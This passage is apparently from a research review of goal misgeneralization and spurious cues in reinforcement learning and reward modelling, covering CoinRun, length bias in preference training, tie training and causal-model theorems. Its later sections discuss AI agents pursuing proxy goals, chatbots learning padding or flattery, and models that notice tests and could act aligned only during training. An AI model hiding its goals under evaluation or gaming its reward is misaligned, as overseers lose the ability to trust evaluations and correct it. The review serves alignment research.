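When no training level separates two goals, the reward contains no information about which one the designer meant. In another maze task from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the line blocked the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time. If the designer had wanted lines, this would be the wrong goal, but nothing in the training reward favoured shape over colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no theory predicts which of several goals an agent will pursue in such a choice.

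One response is to learn several explanations of the training data and then find out which one was intended. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method of this kind for classifiers. It uses labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the new environment, and proceeds in two stages:

1. It trains a network with several output layers, or heads. Every head has to fit the labelled data, but a penalty makes their predictions on the unlabelled data as close as possible to statistically independent.
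2. It finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, asks for their correct labels, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

If every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is then enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues penalise dependence between the heads' predictions because rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that rely on the same feature but give opposite answers on every new example.

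In experiments with cues that matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 labels from the new environment than two ways of fine-tuning a network did with 128. It still needs unlabelled examples on which the candidate explanations disagree, and one of its heads must have learned the right feature.

In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent. They call the general approach, in which an agent extends the concepts it learned in training to new situations, concept extrapolation. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then explored 50 levels without reward where the coin was elsewhere. The algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and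 one for reaching the right-hand end.

A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidate reward functions. In the other version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new kind of level for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

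| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moving right and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent whose goal a person had chosen | 71.70% |

The first agent's score shows how often an agent can get the coin just by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract this score from those of the other agents, which leaves the standard agent with an advantage of 3.63 points and the best agent with 16.20. They describe this as a more than four-fold improvement. The best agent scored 12.57 points higher than the standard one but still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Without results for an agent trained on random coin positions with the true reward, it isn't clear how many of those failures come from a wrong goal and how many from falling into lava or running into monsters.

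The paper's title says the work solves goal misgeneralization, which one game can't establish. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI, the company that developed it. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the agent made good progress with half as many exploratory levels, and described the agent as testing which of its hypotheses best explained the new data. In the published experiment, however, the new levels provided no rewards to test the hypotheses against, and a person chose among them.

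That one answer was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the candidates to two, and one of them was right. Asking a person wouldn't have helped if both had been proxies. CoinRun is a favourable case because the experimenters created the ambiguity by fixing the position of a single object.

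## Misleading cues in language-model preference training

A program can't check the quality of a chatbot's answer to an open-ended question, so developers rely on human judgement. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

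A reward model can learn to reward any cue that tends to accompany the preferred answer, such as length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined 700,000 comparisons and found that the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. A chatbot trained with a reward model that rewards length learns to pad its answers.

### One equation for two coefficients

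Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Ordinary training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, so it is ERM with pairs of answers as examples.

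Suppose the score is $r = aq + b\ell$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $\ell$ its length in hundreds of words. People choose by quality alone, with a coefficient of 1. In every training pair, though, the better answer is also longer, by 200 words for each point of quality. If the better answer leads by $d$ points, the model's predicted probability is

$$\sigma(ad + 2bd) = \sigma\big((a+2b)\,d\big).$$

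The data therefore determine only that $a+2b=1$. Three of the many solutions are below, with the probability each gives to the longer answer.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Longer answer one point better, by 200 words | Equally good, 200 words longer | One point worse, 400 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Mixture | 0.2 | 0.4 | 73% | 69% | 80% |
| Length only | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 88% |

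All three fit the training pairs equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the mixture, because each step changes $b$ by twice as much as $a$. If the developer had measured length in thousands of words, gradient descent would have ended with $a \approx 0.96$. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a cue that correlates perfectly with quality can't be distinguished from quality.

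Real data are less extreme, since the shorter answer often wins. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied what happens when the correlation is imperfect. They analysed direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, using as the score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

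Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. For models that are linear in their features and differences in score that stay small, the weights $\tilde\theta$ that DPO adds satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between winner and loser, and $\Sigma$ is the average product of those differences. A cue can gain weight because winners have more of it on average, or because it correlates with quality and takes over some of quality's weight. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that if either condition holds, the cue "generically" keeps a nonzero weight even with unlimited data.

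The word "generically" excludes an important case. If people choose by a Bradley–Terry rule that depends only on quality features the model can measure exactly, then for small differences $\mu$ is proportional to $\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, where $\theta^\dagger$ holds people's weights on the features. The solution is then proportional to $\theta^\dagger$, which gives length zero weight, and the two effects cancel. Given Ge and colleagues' theorem on maximum likelihood, we should expect this when the model is well specified.

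A model keeps giving weight to length when length helps predict the winner beyond what the measured quality features can. This is probably usual, because a reward model estimates quality from text imperfectly. In the neural-network experiment by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, the quality features were also noisy, so the cue helped predict quality. When the experimenters reversed the cue, the trained networks were right about 25% of the time, whether they had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

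### Adding comparisons

Liu and colleagues tried to break the link between cue and quality by making new comparisons out of old ones. For each prompt, they also took the answers to two other prompts chosen at random, and labelled the new pairs by two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for a different one.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

An off-topic answer is as likely to be long as short, so length does little to predict the winner in these pairs. To remove easy pairs, Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original 700,000 pairs, this made 2.4 million.

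Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter language model. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. They suggest that misleading cues matter less in mathematics and coding.

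In another test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. The model trained on the extra comparisons chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which focuses more on quality itself. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists what makes an answer to a question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these ways while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also trains the model to treat two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question. *Robust Reward Modeling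 for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the effect of spurious attributes and Crome as strengthening that of causal ones.

The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent for Bradley–Terry reward models built on three language models.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
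| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

With the largest of these models, Crome was 10.9 points ahead of RRM on safety questions but 3.3 points behind on hard chat questions. The safety gain may have little to do with length or style, because Gemini's rewrites also contain information about which answers are harmful, and the reward model could have learned from that.

To test how much Crome depends on the model that writes the new answers, Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B in experiments on reward models that read both answers together and predict the winner. Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They suggest the remaining lead may show that Crome's strength lies in its causal method, but the halving suggests that the knowledge of the model writing the answers contributes too.

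They also tested the reward models on RewardBench questions and answers that had been paraphrased or given odd punctuation or irrelevant text. Crome did better than its rivals on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But it lost 19.8% of its accuracy relative to the original test, and RRM lost 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead on the altered questions came from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

### The missing control

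For IRM or Group DRO, one can ask whether ordinary training on the same data would have done as well. With RRM and Crome, ordinary training on the added data is the method. RRM only changes the training set. Crome has a separate term in its loss for ties,

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. But this is just the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the two possible winners.

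A useful control would add the same amount of data without separating the cue from quality. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the robust model trained on 2.4 million pairs and the baseline on 700,000. Each made one pass through its data, so the robust model also trained for more than three times as many steps. Srivastava and colleagues came closer to this control by training a version that kept the rewritten answers but left out the ties. Every version with ties did better than the one without, which is evidence that the ties help, but the versions with ties also had more kinds of data.

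### Changing the objective

ODIN, an earlier method, changes the training objective without adding comparisons. It gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length. Liu and colleagues compared the reward models by using each to rank answers, then training chatbots on those rankings with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4, and the first is adjusted for length.

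| Reward model | MT-Bench score | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

ODIN raised the adjusted win rate by about 15 points, compared with 19 for RRM, so a new objective may achieve much of the gain when someone has identified the cue and can measure it. But ODIN's unadjusted win rate was four points below the ordinary reward model's, while RRM improved both win rates. The ties added less than a point to either win rate, and the MT-Bench score was higher without them. Most of RRM's gain must therefore come from the pairs that match an on-topic answer with an off-topic one.

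Penalizing the link between score and cue can also remove credit for quality. In the worked example, scores are uncorrelated with length in the training data only when $a+2b=0$, which makes the model indifferent between the two answers in every training pair. Srivastava and colleagues cite a broader penalty by Wang and others (2025), based on MMD, the distance between distributions that one of DomainBed's algorithms uses. They note that it too works against cues named in advance. If such a penalty makes the scores of long and short answers follow the same distribution, it has the same drawback wherever longer answers are better on average.

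An invariance penalty like IRM's would need at least two sources of comparisons in which the cue relates differently to quality. Suppose the better answer is longer by 200 words per point of quality in one source and by 300 in the other. If $a$ is the reward model's weight on quality and $b$ its weight on each 100 words of length, fitting both sources requires $a+2b=1$ and $a+3b=1$, so $b=0$. Ordinary training on the pooled data would also find this solution, because no other fits all the pairs. If the ratio is the same in both sources, the penalty cannot detect the cue.

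Group DRO could treat the pairs in which the shorter answer won as a separate group. In the worked example that group is empty, so reweighting the groups wouldn't help. In Liu and colleagues' data it contains up to 40% of the pairs, and a program can find them by counting words, which is far easier than labelling the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Pairs can't be grouped this way by a cue that nobody has thought to measure. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues point out that existing work on robust preference training deals with random or adversarial failures and assumes that the model's features are valid for the task.

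### What a tie adds

A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose tie training, in which developers add ties to the training set, pick the "winner" of each at random, and leave the loss unchanged.

In the worked example, if two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores higher by $2b$. The mixture model has $b=0.4$, so the difference is 0.8. The loss is 0.37 if the longer answer is labeled the winner and 1.17 if the shorter one is, an average of 0.77. At $b=0$ the loss is 0.69 either way, which is the lowest possible average. The tie therefore supplies the missing second equation, $b=0$, and the ordinary pairs then give $a=1$. A tie between two answers of the same length would not constrain $b$.

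When length carries some extra information about the winner, the ordinary pairs favour a positive $b$ and the ties favour zero, so the result is a compromise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, $\lambda_0$ the variance of the cue differences in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ their variance in the ties. If the variances are the same for every cue and the cues don't correlate with one another, the weight on the cues shrinks to at most

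$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. With $\sigma^2$ five times $\lambda_0$, this is 64% for a training set with 10% ties, 38% with 25%, and 17% with 50%. Simulations with linear models matched the formula.

In the neural-network experiment, using a training set with 25% ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the cue was reversed. The improvement appeared only with larger training sets, because with few pairs most errors come from the shortage of data, which ties don't fix.

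### Hotels and emojis

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on recommending one of two invented hotels. Some features, including price, distance and star rating, determined which hotel was better. Others, such as lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a post about the same work, gives results for a second set of ties in which the hotels differed less in the irrelevant features. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

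| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| Ordinary pairs and low-contrast ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| Ordinary pairs and high-contrast ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The models trained with ties had more data, because the ties were added to the full set of ordinary pairs. The two sets of ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference between them in the last column must come from the kind of tie. It is less clear what produced the first 13 points. Thornley and colleagues argue that extra ordinary pairs wouldn't have produced them, but their evidence comes from the neural network that didn't improve between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, not from a language model.

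A later experiment kept the number of ties fixed and varied only which ones the model trained on. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how strongly a tie pushes on the cue weights. If $m$ is the difference in score that the current model gives the two answers and $d$ is their difference in the cues, the push is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d.$$

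A tie provides no training signal if the model already scores the two answers equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, used it to score a pool of ties, and selected those with the largest differences between the two scores. RRM's filter is similar and keeps a tie only if the ordinary reward model gives one answer at least a 70% probability of being preferred. A large difference is only a rough guide to which ties will help, because training on a tie can also increase the model's reliance on the cues. Ties interact with the ordinary pairs, and reducing the weight on one cue may increase the weight on another.

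They tested this on a version of the hotel task and on real pairs of safe and unsafe answers with emojis added. The safe answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

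These comparisons use the same loss and the same number of ties, so their results can be attributed to the content of the added data more clearly than the RRM and Crome results can. None of them uses a new objective. However, the experimenters had inserted the cues themselves and could reverse them at will. Both teams name natural preference data as the next step, and nobody has yet shown that tie training reduces padding or flattery in a chatbot trained on real human comparisons.

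### Labels for equal answers

Adding ties to the training data may lower performance on ordinary tasks. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the DPO loss to give ties their own probability. With this change, they could add ties in translation and summarization without the drop in performance they saw when they added the same pairs under the standard loss. In the hotel task, by contrast, adding ties under the standard loss left accuracy on the training distribution at 92%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because removing a cue can lower the score on the usual test data if the cue helps there.

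*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels ties by style instead of at random. If the preferred answers in the ordinary pairs tend to have a certain style, it always makes the answer in the other style win the tie, and it weights the ties so that the average difference in style is zero at the start of training. This removes the first of the two effects in the DPO analysis but not the second, in which style gains weight through its correlation with facts. Inverted labels can also overcorrect. In the worked example, if the shorter answer won every tie and the ties had enough weight, $b$ would become negative and the model would prefer short answers for being short. Randomly labeled ties avoid this because their loss is lowest at $b=0$.

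Readers of the post by Thornley and colleagues raised a more basic objection. One said that weakening a spurious correlation by changing the dataset was "somewhat like cheating", and asked how the method would handle the cue of looking good to a fallible judge. Thornley and colleagues replied that this kind of change is especially easy to make. Nobody has to name or measure the cues, because a varied set of ties will differ in many of them by chance. This is an advantage over ODIN, which requires length to be specified as a cue in advance.

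But someone still has to judge whether the two answers are equally good. If the judge slightly prefers long answers, the pairs that look tied will tend to contain a better short answer and a worse long one. In the worked example, suppose the judge adds 0.1 points for every hundred words. Two answers that seem equal but differ by 200 words then differ by 0.2 points in true quality, and random labels require $2b = 0.2a$. Together with $a+2b=1$, this gives $a \approx 0.83$ and $b \approx 0.08$. This is much better than the mixture model, but it retains the judge's full bias of 0.1 points of quality per hundred words.

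In an exchange with one reader, Thornley and colleagues agreed that if the best available judgement is a careful human one, ties based on it can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance but can't correct errors that the careful judge also makes.

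## What the record implies for training towards an intended goal

Ties add human knowledge that the ordinary comparisons lack. Researchers disagree about whether training towards an intended goal always requires adding such knowledge or whether larger models and more varied data would be enough.

### A cause missing from the data

One argument from 2022 is that ordinary training on a fixed dataset will leave even very large models *causally confused*, or mistaken about what causes what. Its main example appears in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online exchange in which a reader disputes the argument and a proponent replies. In it, sunny weather leads people to wear shorts and to want ice cream. Among people in shorts, 90% want ice cream on sunny days and 25% on other days, but the data don't record the weather.

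Suppose that people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. In one town 80% of days are sunny, and in another 20% are. A person in shorts is then out on a sunny day 94% of the time in the first town and 50% of the time in the second. Since

$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.25 + 0.65\,P(\text{sunny} \mid \text{shorts}),$$

the right prediction is 86% in the first town and 58% in the second. ERM on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns predicts 72%, which is about 14 points off in each. More data from the same towns only makes the 72% more precise. It doesn't help that the training data include the town where the model will be used, unless the model can tell the towns apart.

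The mistake can be worse when an agent acts on the prediction. If shorts have no effect on appetite, 58% of people in shorts in the less sunny town still want ice cream, compared with 29% of everyone else. An agent tasked with selling ice cream might therefore hand out shorts, which would not increase sales.

Proponents of the argument doubted that invariance methods would solve the problem, because the methods need environment labels, which may be hard to get, and it was unclear whether they worked in practice. The near tie on DomainBed supports the doubt about whether they work. In the ice cream example, as in the food-stamp example, there is no stable relationship to find, because the overall share of people who want ice cream also differs between the towns (77% and 38%).

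The reader in the exchange objects that a neural network can infer hidden variables, such as the common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. The proponent replies that the network could produce candidates for such variables but couldn't identify the right ones without environment labels or data from interventions.

For prediction, the objection seems stronger than the reply. If people use sunscreen exactly when it is sunny, a model with data on sunscreen use can predict ice cream sales correctly in any town without representing the sun. Reddy and colleagues' summary statistics helped in a similar way. The reply is stronger when the model has to choose actions, because the same data don't show whether handing out sunscreen would increase ice cream sales.

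*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the stronger claim that systems that learn only from observations, supposedly including virtually all current language models, provably can't work out the effects of interventions. But the mathematical result only rules this out for systems without extra causal knowledge, and text contains a lot of causal knowledge. For example, language models can learn from the text of clinical trial reports, which describe what happened when someone intervened. Fokoué also recommends IRM as the remedy for distribution shift, which is hard to reconcile with IRM's results on DomainBed.

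Some of the original evidence for the argument is now only of historical interest. When someone asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, eight out of ten pictures showed a red one. We can't infer from this how often current image generators make such mistakes.

The proponents were least sure whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one, could override spurious links that a model had already learned. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds suggests that it sometimes can.

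### What a capable agent must know

The optimistic view is that causal confusion comes from a lack of capability, which scale will fix. A shortcut fits only part of a varied dataset, while a correct causal model fits all of it, so more variety should leave fewer shortcuts that work. Yu and colleagues found that the starting weights can matter far more than the training objective, which gives this view some support.

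In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, giving agents more varied experience stopped them from pursuing the wrong goal, without a new objective. The agents played a simple game in which they earned a point for each apple they collected and lost one whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

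A theorem also seems to support the optimists. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs an agent 1 and getting wet costs it 2, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%. A machine forces rain with probability $m$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the agent knows $m$. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella when $m$ passes 0.375, the natural chance of rain $p$ that fits its behaviour satisfies

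$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5,$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. An observer can thus work out the chance of rain just by watching the agent's decisions. With more variables and more kinds of intervention, the same method recovers the causal links among everything that affects the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize.

If the agent's regret is never more than $\delta$, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which:

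- the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment (carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather);
- the best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are;
- the agent does well after every local intervention, which changes one variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions;
- the agent knows which change has occurred, and the observer knows the utility function.

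The third condition is very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. They also point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so the theorem doesn't show that scale will produce a robust agent.

The theorem also does not show that a robust agent will have the right goal. It measures regret against one given utility. If that utility is the designer's intended goal, an agent with low regret after every change already pursues the intended goal in all those situations. The theorem therefore assumes what a designer worried about goal misgeneralization would want to prove.

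Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. For example, an agent that wants to stay dry and one that wants to get wet would both benefit from the same knowledge of the weather.

The umbrella theorem doesn't apply to a mouse in a maze, because the mouse's moves change its situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps in an environment they can fully observe. The agent receives a goal and has to succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal with up to $n$ successive subgoals. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ of each possible change in the environment, with an error of at most

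$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, this is about 0.11. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also takes the goal as given. They compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to infer a goal. Their theorem uses a policy and a goal to recover a world model.

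Even if such an agent accepts any goal, the designer still has to state the right one, and in the theorem a goal is a logical formula about states of the environment and the agent's actions. Nobody has such a formula for "be honest", and how an agent interprets the English words depends on its training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example with Gopher, an early large language model. The prompt told Gopher to evaluate an expression once it had values for all the variables, but each of the ten worked examples contained two unknowns. When a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The example shows that a model can follow a pattern in its examples instead of the stated instruction, though Gopher is too old to show how often current models do this.

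### Goals that agree in training

A third view is that no training objective can choose between goals that agree on all the training data. Let $T$ contain everything an agent could do in its training levels, and let $R$ and $R'$ be two reward functions, such as one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. For any objective $J$ that uses only rewards from training,

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau) \;\text{ for all } \tau \in T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi; R) = J(\pi; R') \;\text{ for every agent } \pi.$$

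Training therefore produces the same agent whichever goal the designer meant. If the two goals later require incompatible actions, that agent must fail at one of them. This applies to ERM, IRM, Group DRO and minimax regret. An extra term in the objective, such as a penalty on large weights, can break a tie between agents, but it breaks it the same way for both goals.

The outcome then depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the learner's built-in tendencies, which can have little to do with what the designer wants. In the worked example of a reward model, the weight on quality depended on the unit the developer used to measure length. Fokoué also points out that without assumptions about how the data arise, no algorithm can generalize well across every possible change of environment.

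*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies this view to training a system to answer questions truthfully. Even if every training label is correct, the system may learn to give either the correct answer or the answer the human engineer would give, because both policies are optimal on the training data. The paper accepts Richens and Everitt's conclusion that a robustly capable agent has learned how its environment works, but proves that training may still lead to goal misgeneralization if the environment is ambiguous between goals. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

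The weakness of this view is that goals rarely agree on all the training data. If even a few examples distinguish them, the choice of objective can matter a lot, as it did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the data distinguish it from the right one. In the game with monsters, the agent sometimes received points for eating apples but never for a shield. That was enough to identify the goal, but preferring shields worked well enough in short episodes that training didn't remove the preference.

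A designer who can't tell from the training data which goal an agent has learned might hope to find out by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could predict about an agent's choices in a new situation. They assumed the agent had learned the true effects of its actions in the original environment.

In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, A always works and B works half the time. A second drug then gives all the patients good blood pressure, and the AI must choose a treatment for them. The original 40% contribute 0.2 to A's overall advantage in success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with good blood pressure, so the AI might believe that A would help all of them and B none, or the reverse.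 Its estimate of A's overall advantage can therefore be anywhere from $-0.4$ to $0.8$, and the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

This calculation assumes that the AI values the health measure that its designers used. Suppose it has learned to value a proxy instead, and the observer knows only that the proxy is good in at least 90% of cases where the health measure is good. The range then widens to between $-0.64$ and $0.82$. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range is $-1$ to $1$, so no value is ruled out. Bellot and colleagues also proved that an observer cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision when the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but nothing specifies how.

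Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. Adding information about the agent's internal workings might too, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Either way, the extra certainty comes from new evidence, much as it does when a designer adds a maze with the cheese away from the corner.

### From a wrong feature to a wrong goal

Whether research on spurious features can help here depends on how much a classifier that relies on grass has in common with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. In both cases, a cue and the intended target occur together in training. Like a classifier, an agent can also rely partly on a proxy. In the game with monsters, the agent trained on short episodes collected too many shields, but fewer than an agent that always preferred them would have.

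The analogy is weaker when nobody can supply correct labels for the intended goal. Every picture in Waterbirds has a known bird type, so researchers could measure how often a model went wrong on each background. But people who rate a chatbot's answers may be unable to tell a true answer from one that merely convinces them. The cue is then the raters' approval, which matches the label in every example because it is the label. A held-out test labeled by the same raters can't reveal the problem, however different its questions are. Reward-model research has so far dealt mostly with easier cues, such as length, which researchers can vary while keeping quality the same.

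A more basic difference is that an agent may be able to recognise when it is being trained. A bird classifier processes training and test pictures in the same way. An agent that understands its situation could do what its designers want during training because this serves some other goal, then behave differently once training is over. Adding examples that distinguish this goal from the intended one might not help, because the agent could give the intended response to any training example.

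None of the experiments with IRM, Group DRO or minimax regret tests whether a model would hide its goal during evaluation. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes did not hide the goals they pursued. But the possibility is no longer remote for current systems, because newer open-weight language models more often remark that they seem to be in a test, and this makes them appear safer in evaluations. A model can notice a test without pursuing a hidden goal, but noticing weakens the assumption that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

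The harm from failure also differs. Classifier benchmarks usually report averages, and a near tie in average accuracy is useful to know when each mistake does about the same harm. But a competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that has stopped working. In the coloured-spheres task from *Goal Misgeneralization*, doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, far better than following the misleading partner.

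Continuing to train an agent while it works would correct many mistakes, but only after the agent has made them. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As it became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further training couldn't undo the mistake.
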